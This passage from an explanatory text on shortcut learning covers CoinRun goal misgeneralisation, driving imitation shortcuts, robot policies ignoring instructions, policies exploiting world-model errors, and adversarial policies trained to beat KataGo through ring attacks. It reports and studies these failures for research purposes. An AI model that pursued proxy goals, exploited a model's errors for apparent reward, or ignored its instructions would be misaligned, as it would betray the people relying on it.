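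|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

After training on 100 levels, both networks played those levels almost perfectly but failed on a third of the new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network had nearly closed the gap between practised and new levels. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze where the policy saw only its immediate surroundings, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 training levels and disappeared at about 128,000.

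Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to the 16 games of the Procgen collection and found that policies needed as many as 10,000 training levels to generalise to new ones. They also trained policies on levels in a fixed order, always starting from the same level and moving to the next only after completing the current one. These policies became good at the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Atari games such as Frostbite and Breakout also present nearly the same situations every time, so high scores on them may partly reflect memorising.

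These results support training on many levels, since policies trained on enough of them could play new ones. But the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, which always put the coin at the right-hand end, so even two million levels could not separate a policy that went for the coin from one that simply ran to the right.

### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether a policy had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. They trained it on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The policy still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended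 goal. It differs from reward gaming because the reward was correct and the policy scored badly on it.

Counting only the coins collected could have hidden the problem. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a policy with the same training collected the moved coin in 59 per cent of 50,000 levels. But a program that ran and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin was often in its path.

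Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of policies, varying how often the coin was in a random place during training. Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced it further. Shah and colleagues had a worse result with image classifiers, which did not use the more reliable features even when the simple one was wrong 5 per cent of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that 2 per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 different levels, which are harder to memorise than single pictures.

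How much variation a policy needs is hard to predict. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the policy to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy in a maze game where the cheese it had to find was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position within larger and larger areas around the corner, but the policy kept relying on location until the area was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes mazes in which drawing levels at random from a mix did not solve the problem, however large the area. Choosing levels where the policy fell furthest short of the best possible score made the informative levels more common in training, which solved the problem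 in some cases.

"Run to the end" is only a guess about what the CoinRun policy had learned, since it might have been heading for the wall at the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues checked this by making the wall permeable. The policy reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so its rule was closer to "go right". The network also had a second output, the critic, which forecast future reward and had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its forecasts were highest when the character was next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

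Saying that a policy "pursues" something could be just a figure of speech, so Langosco and colleagues give a definition. Let τ be the path a policy takes. Then p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path averaged over policies that each seek some goal, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over policies that react to their surroundings without any goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

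p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

They tried this on paths they constructed in a 20 × 20 grid. A path that headed efficiently for the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeker. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered until it happened on a memorised route. Nobody can compute these averages for complicated games.

Langosco and colleagues designed their games so that a substitute goal would work perfectly or very well in training. Their results show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how often it would happen by accident. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a broader study of policies from more than 100 training procedures, with each policy tested in over 250 changed environments. It aims to predict from the training procedure which goal a policy will pursue.

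### Copying the driver

The policies in these games learned from reward, but many driving and robot policies learn by imitation, which means training a network to output what a human did at each moment of a recording. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of a shortcut that comes from imitation. A driving policy's camera view includes a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the policy can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so the light can't signal when to start braking.

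They call this causal confusion, because the policy treats an effect of braking as a cause. Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing applies here, since the light is linked to braking in the recordings but can't be used to decide when to brake. The extra information from the dashboard makes the policy worse, because without it the policy would have had to rely on its view of the road. De Haan and colleagues proposed letting the policy act, or querying an expert, to find out which inputs should matter.

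A policy can make the same mistake without a dashboard light, because people mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. Suppose the policy chooses an action ten times a second, and the recorded driver switches between accelerating and braking once every ten seconds. In a test on recorded driving, repeating the driver's last action would then be right for 99 decisions out of 100. It would be wrong only when the driver responds to something, which is when the decision matters, and a car that followed this rule on a real road would never brake for anything. Researchers call this the copycat problem.

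KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents an open recipe for training a camera-based driving policy on about 1,800 hours of public data. It deals with two such shortcuts. One is the car's current speed. A policy that relies on it tends to keep that speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The other is a set of target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead that mark the intended route. Following the points is easier than interpreting the camera images, so a policy may steer towards a point, even one off the road.

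In the first stage of the recipe, the network receives neither the vehicle's speed nor the target points, and learns only to recognise the road and other objects from the camera images. In the second, it learns to drive with the speed but without the target points. The last stage adds the target points and keeps the image-processing part of the network fixed. Even then, the program deletes each of the three points with a probability of 91 per cent, so about 75 per cent of examples (0.91³) have no points at all.

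Withholding the easy cues at first helps prevent gradient starvation. KE:SAI found that adding the target points last worked better than providing them from the start with the same amount of computation. On six sets of driving tests, the finished policy performs about as well as the best published policies trained only by imitation. These results are good evidence that the training method works as a whole, but overall scores do not measure how much of the copycat problem remains.

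### Varying the simulator on purpose

Moving the coin in some levels is a simple case of domain randomisation, which randomly varies a simulator's appearance and physics so that a policy cannot depend on their details. Roboticists use it to reduce the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation controls a real machine.

Engineers list the things that the simulator would otherwise keep constant, such as the colour of the table, the position of the camera, the number of lamps and the friction of a surface. They give each one a range of values. At the start of every simulated event, the program draws a new value from each range, and the policy has to do its task in the resulting world. After training, the engineers run the policy on the real robot, hoping that the real world will resemble another of these simulated variations.

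The two-weight model from the previous section shows why this works for appearances. In that model, the first update to a cue's weight is proportional to the cue's average product with the label. If the simulator randomly sets the sign of a cue of size 3, the cue agrees with the label only half the time, and the average is 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Training then no longer pushes the network to use the cue, and any weight the cue already has only causes errors.

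Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network to find objects on a table using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. It had learned to ignore the unrealistic features of the pictures, so they did not have to look real.

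A policy cannot ignore physical properties such as friction or weight, because the right action often depends on them. It has to either find a movement that works across the whole range of values or infer the object's properties from the first moments of contact. The policy for OpenAI's robot hand had a memory, which made the second approach possible. The hand kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, although the simulation had included neither. But it solved the Rubik's Cube only 20 per cent of the time from the hardest starting positions, and 60 per cent of the time from easier ones that needed 15 turns.

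Randomisation has drawbacks even when it works. For example, it made the hand's camera system less accurate in simulation. Randomising over a wider range makes the task harder and usually favours more cautious behaviour.

Randomisation does not guarantee that a policy will work when real conditions fall outside the randomised range. The policy may still cope, as with the glove and the CoinRun replication, or it may fail, as with the cheese in the maze. Engineers can often widen a range that is too narrow. A property that the simulator lacks is a worse problem, because there is no range to widen. If the simulated cloth cannot stretch, varying colours and weights will not teach a policy about stretching.

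### Walking and handling objects

Walking has transferred well from simulation to reality. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for a four-legged robot in simulation. The robot then completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for human hikers. Walking suits training in simulation because a simulator can model a stiff body on firm ground quite well, and a robot that slips can often correct itself on the next step.

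Handling objects is harder because the result depends on small details of contact, and a robot that drops something may not be able to pick it up again. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that most standard tests involve picking up, pushing or rearranging rigid objects. Testing a robot on folding cloth, threading cables or fitting pegs into holes requires measuring force, slipping and jamming. The standard tests don't measure these, so a good score on them is only weak evidence that a robot can do such tasks.

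Many current robots learn to handle objects from recorded demonstrations as well as from simulation. Their policies are often vision-language-action models, which are networks trained first on pictures and text, then to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually then fine-tune the model by training it a little more on the particular task.

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, tested how well four such policies cope with clutter. They fine-tuned each one on 500 simulated demonstrations per task and then put three to five irrelevant objects on the table. They also trained a version of each policy with an extra term in the loss that directed its attention to the robot and the objects that mattered. The averages for four of the tasks (stacking blocks, making coffee,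 threading a needle-like part and fitting a square nut) are:

| Policy | Usual scene | Irrelevant objects added | Irrelevant objects added, attention guided in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69% | 36% | 59% |
| SmolVLA | 84% | 45% | 74% |
| π0.5 | 88% | 54% | 81% |
| Motus | 90% | 64% | 85% |

Clutter can make the task itself harder, for instance by blocking the arm, but the guided policies regained most of the loss in the same kind of clutter. Most of the original drop must therefore have come from what the policies had learned to look at.

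Robots can fail for reasons other than shortcuts. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a policy that predicts a video of what will happen along with its own actions, which gives some indication of where it goes wrong. In 19 of 20 failures in ordinary scenes, the policy correctly predicted the bad result, such as an object landing beside its target, but acted wrongly anyway. When the scenes' appearance was randomly changed, 13 of 20 failures came from misreading the scene, which was rare in ordinary scenes. In some of these, the policy reached for the wrong object and predicted that it would.

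### Robots that ignore the instruction

If every training scene goes with only one task, a robot can take the shortcut of inferring the task from the scene and ignoring its written instructions. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can. The recordings of the two tasks came from different laboratories.

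The collection is large, but Xing and colleagues found that it consists of fragments. Each laboratory recorded a narrow set of tasks from a few camera positions, and the pictures from different laboratories hardly overlap. To show why this matters, they consider two equally large sets of recordings with no tasks or viewpoints in common. They measure how far a recording's viewpoint gives away its task on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and derive

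link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sets, measured in bits. If each set has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1, so a policy needs only the viewpoint. If each has 16 equally common tasks and 16 equally common viewpoints, each of the four quantities contributes 4 bits, C is 16 and the link drops to 0.2.

More recordings of the same kind leave C unchanged, so they don't weaken the link. Even wide variety within each set does not remove it, because the viewpoint still indicates which set a recording came from. The link disappears only if the two sets have the same mix of tasks or the same mix of viewpoints. As with the cow on the beach, the collection has to include unusual combinations, in this case of task and viewpoint.

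Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, turned this into a direct test. They trained policies on two simulated tasks, each with its own camera angle, and then crossed them by giving the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which the policy attempted the task that matched the camera angle instead of the instruction. With the largest difference in angle, the averages over three training runs were:

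| Policy | Success with the usual pairing | Success when crossed | Shortcut rate when crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language network | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

Three of the policies ignored the instruction almost completely, although this could not be seen from their scores on the usual pairing. SmolVLA never took the shortcut, but it completed only 10 per cent of the crossed trials, so a shortcut rate of zero does not mean that a policy works. All the policies learned from the same demonstrations, so the differences must come from their design and earlier training. General ability did not prevent shortcuts. SmolVLA often took the shortcut when Gerigk and colleagues gave it the vision-language network with the best scores on general tests.

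They repeated the test on a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. When only the cup's colour was paired with the side, SmolVLA followed 77.5 per cent of the crossed instructions and never took the shortcut. When a blue towel in the background was also paired with one side, it followed 47.5 per cent and took the shortcut in 27.5 per cent. The version with the older network took the shortcut every time. Both models had succeeded in every trial with the usual pairing.

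Gerigk and colleagues also tried making the visual cues to the task unstable during training, so that following the instruction became easier than relying on the cues. This cut π0's shortcut rate from 99 per cent to zero and raised its success rate in crossed trials from zero to 48 per cent. With π0.5, it worked in only two of three training runs.

The cue in these tests was planted and perfect, and there were only two tasks, so the 99 per cent figure does not estimate how often robots ignore people in practice. The case of the spoon and the Coke can is more worrying in that respect, because nobody planted the cue.

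### Simulators that are themselves learned

Writing a simulator for cloth, liquids and fingers is hard, so some developers train a network to simulate them instead. An action-conditioned world model takes a picture of a scene and a series of robot commands and generates a video of the predicted result. Waymo's generated tornadoes and elephants come from a related kind of model. Philip Koopman's question about the ground truth also applies to these models, and for robot arms, researchers can check the answer directly.

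*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested video-generating models on 335 recordings of two robots and of human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The team gave each model the first image and the exact movements from a recording, then compared the generated video with what really happened. About 40 per cent of the attempts in the recordings with human operators failed. In one failed attempt, the gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp. The team has released the recordings and the scoring program, and the project's site has a public leaderboard.

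One measure is how closely things in the generated video stay to their real positions, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first 30 seconds with one of the robots, a model called Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object it was handling, while another called IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The arm scored higher than the object for every model, probably because the commands specify where the arm goes, while the object's movement depends on contact. Errors also build up because each new stretch of video continues from the last. Over whole recordings, Cosmos 3's overall score fell from 54 to 27. The best model, GE-Sim 2.0, fell only from 74 to 63, but its videos matched just 60 per cent of the physical results the testers checked, such as whether the gripper was holding a cup.

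A world model may also have learned a shortcut. Its training videos mostly show people or robots succeeding, so when a gripper closes near an object, the object usually rises. A model that always shows the object rising will be right most of the time. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, looked for this tendency in models that also forecast how well a robot's actions will turn out. In one group of simulated tasks, a released model gave a favourable forecast, above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, for 79 per cent of the 484 action sequences that actually failed. When one success was compared with one failure, the model's forecast was higher for the success only about half the time, no better than guessing.

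In another group of tasks, the model's forecasts were too pessimistic instead. It gave favourable forecasts for under 3 per cent of the failures, but it also gave unfavourable ones for nearly all the successes. In both groups, its forecasts did not distinguish actions that would work from those that would fail.

Xu and colleagues improved the forecasts by training the model on altered demonstrations. They took successful demonstrations, changed the movements partway through, for example by opening the gripper too soon, and ran the altered versions to see whether they failed. After this training, favourable forecasts for failures in the first group fell to an average of 38 per cent. Training on the same number of failures from a policy's own attempts helped much less. The average difference between forecasts for successes and failures was 0.014 with those failures, compared with 0.124 with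 the altered demonstrations. An altered demonstration starts the same way as the original, so only the change in movement can explain a different result. An ordinary failure may differ from a success in many other ways, and the model can use any of them as a cue.

In an invented example, a careful grasp takes four seconds and really works 90 per cent of the time, while a hasty one takes two seconds and works 20 per cent of the time. The policy is rewarded for the number of objects lifted per minute. In reality the careful grasp lifts 13.5 objects a minute and the hasty one lifts 6. If the world model turns 80 per cent of failures into successes, the careful grasp appears to work 98 per cent of the time and lift 14.7 objects a minute, while the hasty one appears to work 84 per cent of the time and lift 25.2. Training in this model would lead the policy to use the hasty grasp, and more training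 would reinforce it. In a test inside the same model, the policy would appear to have improved.

Researchers who train robots this way describe the same danger. *WoVR* (2026) reports that a policy that relies on long generated runs learns to aim for imaginary successes. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that policies may exploit a model's errors instead of learning actions that work in reality. WoVR's partial solution is to start generated runs shortly before decisive moments, so that errors have less time to build up, while HaWMPO scores each run for how reliable it seems. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot that uses a world model only to choose its next action is exposed to the model's errors differently from a policy trained in one, because training builds those errors into the policy itself.

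False successes also distort the evaluation of policies. In *DreamTrue* (2026), researchers ran the actions of four policies through world models and compared the apparent success rates with those from a conventional simulator. With the baseline model, the relationship was roughly

apparent rate = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087

so a policy that succeeded 10 per cent of the time appeared to succeed about 18 per cent of the time. Training on altered actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The inflation was worst for the weakest policies, whose many failed grasps gave the model the most opportunities to invent a success.

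## Opponents trained to beat superhuman Go programs

A robot policy may fail because its simulator models cloth or friction inaccurately. Go doesn't have this problem, because a program can apply the rules exactly and a simulated game is a real game. A program that trains against itself also always faces an opponent that plays to win, and the best programs have played enough of these games to become far stronger than any human. If training on many simulated events makes policies reliable anywhere, it should do so in Go.

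Most of the research uses KataGo, a free program by David Wu that learns from self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Its training up to 2022 took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. KataGo looks ahead before each move and plays better with more search steps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated that the 2022 version without search was as strong as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 search steps per move, it was much stronger than the best humans.

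### Groups and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last of them, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is said to be alive. It is safe because the opponent can never fill both eyes at once.

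Two opposing groups without eyes often end up in a race. Each player fills the other group's liberties one move at a time, and the group with more liberties usually survives.

A ring is a group that closes into a loop around some of the opponent's stones. The opponent can capture it like any other group, by surrounding it from outside while keeping the stones inside alive. A short explanation is enough to teach even a novice how to defend a ring.

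### Training the attacker

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained only to make one particular policy fail. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained a new network in games against it. The method resembled self-play, but the new network learned only from its own moves, so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. It also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. The attack therefore required the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but it did not require access to the network's weights.

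A network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo, so it has few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against an early, weak version of KataGo. They moved it to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold, and later gradually increased KataGo's search.

The first attacker reached positions in which KataGo passed too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn, so the attacker then passed to end the game. It won because its stray stones inside KataGo's territory stopped that territory from counting under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. The attacker trained with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

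They repeated the attack on the patched program, using just under 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring, then surrounded and captured it. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move. When KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of a lost game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

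The attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. It therefore wins through a specific weakness in KataGo and not through greater skill. Game theorists measure such weaknesses by a policy's exploitability:

E(π) = max_σ u(σ, π) − v

Here π is the frozen policy and u(σ, π) is the average result of an opponent σ against it, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The maximum is over all opponents, and v is the opponent's result if both sides play perfectly. If the opponent plays black and white equally often, v is 0, so a perfect policy has an exploitability of 0. An attacker that wins 97 per cent of games shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, out of a possible 1. Nobody can compute the maximum for a game with about 10¹⁷² positions, so attacks only give a lower bound on exploitability.

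Without retraining, the attacker also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs and chooses its moves by predicting KataGo's replies.

People exploit the weakness more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time, without a computer's help. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a guide to the trick, the program tends to play elsewhere when it should be defending stones in danger of capture. Pelrine won even after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a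 head start of two stones when he beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. KataGo also had to move within 20 seconds, as reported in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game, Shin avoided fights and built up territory.

### Training until the attacks fail

In response, Wu began training KataGo against the ring attack in December 2022, starting about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo playing without search won 94 per cent of 2,000 games against the original attacker, according to the research project's page *Early adversarial training*. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker against the new version, and the attacker began winning again, with the ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

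Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold. They began with a KataGo version from December 2023 that had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long and never lost to the original attacker. Fine-tuning the attacker brought its win rate back up to 92 per cent, with 8 per cent of the compute used for the defence.

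Another attacker exploited an unrelated flaw and won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps. Go forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo gave away two stones in a situation where it needed to capture one back, and this rule blocked the recapture. KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. But Wu reports, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its results, that varying the rule in these positions did not change the network's predictions. The network had the information but did not use it, as with the stop lines in the Tartu driving policy.

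The second defence directly tested the idea of training until failures stop. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until its results stopped improving, with 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, the final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, losing only a few per cent of games.

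The attacker trained against that final version still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 search steps. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker, starting from an early network that had not yet learned the ring attack and had never played against the versions in between. It learned another ring attack and won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute.

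The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional layer passes information only between nearby points, while a transformer layer can compare any two points on the board directly. The new program learned entirely from its own games and reached the level of top humans at 32,768 search steps, but it too lost to ring attacks.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
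|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attacker | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | original ring attacker | none | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | fine-tuned | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | fine-tuned | 100,000 | 18% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | fine-tuned | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
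| KataGo after nine rounds | fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | fine-tuned | 65,536 | 78% |

### What the defences achieved

The nine rounds did protect KataGo, but only in combination with high search. Under those conditions, the fresh attacker stopped improving at a 4 per cent win rate, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended program. At 256 search steps, the fresh attacker was winning most of its games after 500 processor-days of training, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the undefended program.

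Defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if someone finds a way to generate them with less compute. Wu's comment on *Beyond the Board* gives a reason to doubt this. Ring fights differ in the size of the ring, its eyes, the state of the stones inside, the liberties of every group involved, and much else, so the number of combinations is enormous. An attacker can win with only one combination that works, so its training doesn't push it to find others. The nine attackers may therefore have covered very few of the combinations.

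Another reply is that ordinary opponents don't find the flaw. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before them. For a player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, this record matters more than a 97 per cent loss rate against an opponent trained to beat it. Likewise, if nothing in a policy's environment is trying to defeat it, the right measure is its failure rate on natural events, which search methods such as those for driving simulators can estimate.

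But an opponent chooses which events occur, and if it can steer every game into a ring, it doesn't matter that rings are otherwise rare. Also, only the first attacker has to discover the trick. After Wang and colleagues published their games, other people used it by hand against several of the strongest programs.

The contest was arguably unfair, because KataGo could not learn from its defeats while the attacker practised against it. Nobody can train an opponent for thousands of processor-days against a frozen copy of a professional player, so we don't know how exploitable people would be under the same conditions. Tseng and colleagues partly address this objection by also checking whether the defended programs made game-losing blunders that a human would not, and all of them did.

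### What the network may have learned

Wu has suggested an explanation for the mistake, in a post that the forum user luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*. A network may have learned to judge whether a group is alive by something like starting at one stone and following the group in every direction, counting eyes and liberties until it reaches each end. A large ring has no end, so the network would keep going round and count the same liberties several times.

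Suppose a ring with 6 liberties is losing a race against a surrounding group that has 9. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets 12, so the ring appears to be winning and KataGo doesn't defend it.

The faulty method is a shortcut that works because groups in ordinary games rarely close into large loops. Wu estimates that it works on more than 99.9 per cent of the data from natural games. Even when rings do form, some survive because they have enough liberties. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that handles loops.

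In another forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know this without reverse-engineering the network. Wu agreed that it was "not proven", but had evidence. KataGo forecasts which player will own each point at the end of the game, so Wu could edit a position and see how the forecast for a group changed. Across many positions, the large error appeared when an added connection closed the group into a ring, but not when he made other changes, such as only surrounding a group. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then diverged strongly in a few places in the 26th. Training on ring positions changed the activity in those same places. These tests locate the error well, but they don't establish the exact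 counting procedure.

The reason networks learn a faulty method is also uncertain. Wu first blamed convolution, because it passes information about eyes and liberties across the board step by step. He had found the same misjudgements in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which are also convolutional. But the transformer program was beaten too, so convolution cannot be the whole cause, although architecture may still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on human games, one purely convolutional and one with transformer layers mixed in. They played each against the original ring attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70 per cent of games against the convolutional network and 24 per cent against the mixed one. However, they did not train a new attacker against the mixed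 network, and new attackers had broken KataGo's defences.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, where both sides are equally strong and judge positions the same way, so neither side's evaluation favors rings and the program explores them little. Wu later argued similarly that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well, and that what it learns about other large races does not carry over to them.

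The rarity of rings explains the original flaw better than it explains why the repairs failed. After nine rounds, KataGo had trained on many rings, but it still lost to variants that a human would find no harder to handle. It had probably learned to deal with particular kinds of ring without learning a robust concept of a ring. Changing the training games themselves might help more. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposes a form of self-play for chess that seeks out positions the network misjudges, and suggests that this could make programs harder to attack.

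### Superhuman play and perfect play

In simpler games, researchers can look for such gaps without training an attacker, because a solver can calculate the best moves exactly. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below and to the right. Whoever has to take the top left square loses.

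Kong and colleagues also trained versions with an extra term in the loss that rewarded the solver's moves. The network, the search and the self-play stayed the same. The table covers 60 games per program:

| Game | Moves that match the solver, self-play only | Moves that match, with the solver's help | Games without a mistake, self-play only | Games without a mistake, with the solver's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
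| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 61% | 95% | 0 | 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47% | 100% | 0 | 60 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The Connect Four solver gives faster wins a higher score, so some of the mistakes may only have delayed a win. But in a sample game, the program repeatedly moved between winning, drawn and losing positions.

On square Chomp boards, the program trained by self-play alone matched the solver on every winning turn of the sample games. These boards have an easy winning method. The player takes the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves two equal arms, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. Adding one column destroys the symmetry, and nobody knows a comparably simple rule for the resulting board. The program played poorly on that board, so the results fit the simplicity bias seen in image networks.

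The solver's help made a large difference in Chomp, so the network could evidently represent much better play than it had learned from self-play. This supports the suspicion about self-play in Go. Yet the program that made no mistakes in its own games on the 10 × 11 board matched the solver in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. On the 9 × 10 board, the program that had the solver's help did better on random positions, matching the solver in all 34. These samples are too small to show a general pattern.

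KataGo also makes mistakes in some Go endgames that solvers can handle. In *Analyzing KataGo*, Husna found that it succeeded in 90.8 per cent of its matches against an exact solver on specially constructed endgame puzzles. Such errors matter little against human opponents, who make more of them. The ring flaw is more serious because an opponent can trigger it at will.

In 2026 KataGo moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells game analysis, describes the new networks as significantly stronger and less prone to misreading complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a test of them against a newly trained attacker. The earlier transformer program's losses suggest that changing the architecture alone has not removed the flaw.

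## What is found inside trained networks

Wu relied mainly on KataGo's outputs to work out how it probably miscounts liberties. Researchers can also examine a network directly, because they can read every weight and intermediate result. This is difficult because there are at least thousands of these numbers, often billions, and none of them has a label.

### Reading a property and changing it

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, known as its activity and written h here. A probe is a small model trained to read a given property from that list. The simplest kind is linear and estimates the property as

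w · h + b

Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the property, fit w and b, and check the probe on new inputs.

An intervention changes a network's activity partway through a run, and the later layers then compute from the changed activity. Researchers can set part of the activity to zero (ablation), replace it with activity from a different input (patching), or shift it until a probe for a property gives a different reading. If the output then changes as it would if the property itself had changed, the network was using that property.

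*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot policies, distinguishes three findings that people often confuse. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on inputs like the probe's training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after researchers change the things the property depends on. It is steerable if changing its signal changes what the network does. The test for strong decodability is needed because a probe can also learn a shortcut. For example, a probe for a robot's progress on its task might only be reading the elapsed time.

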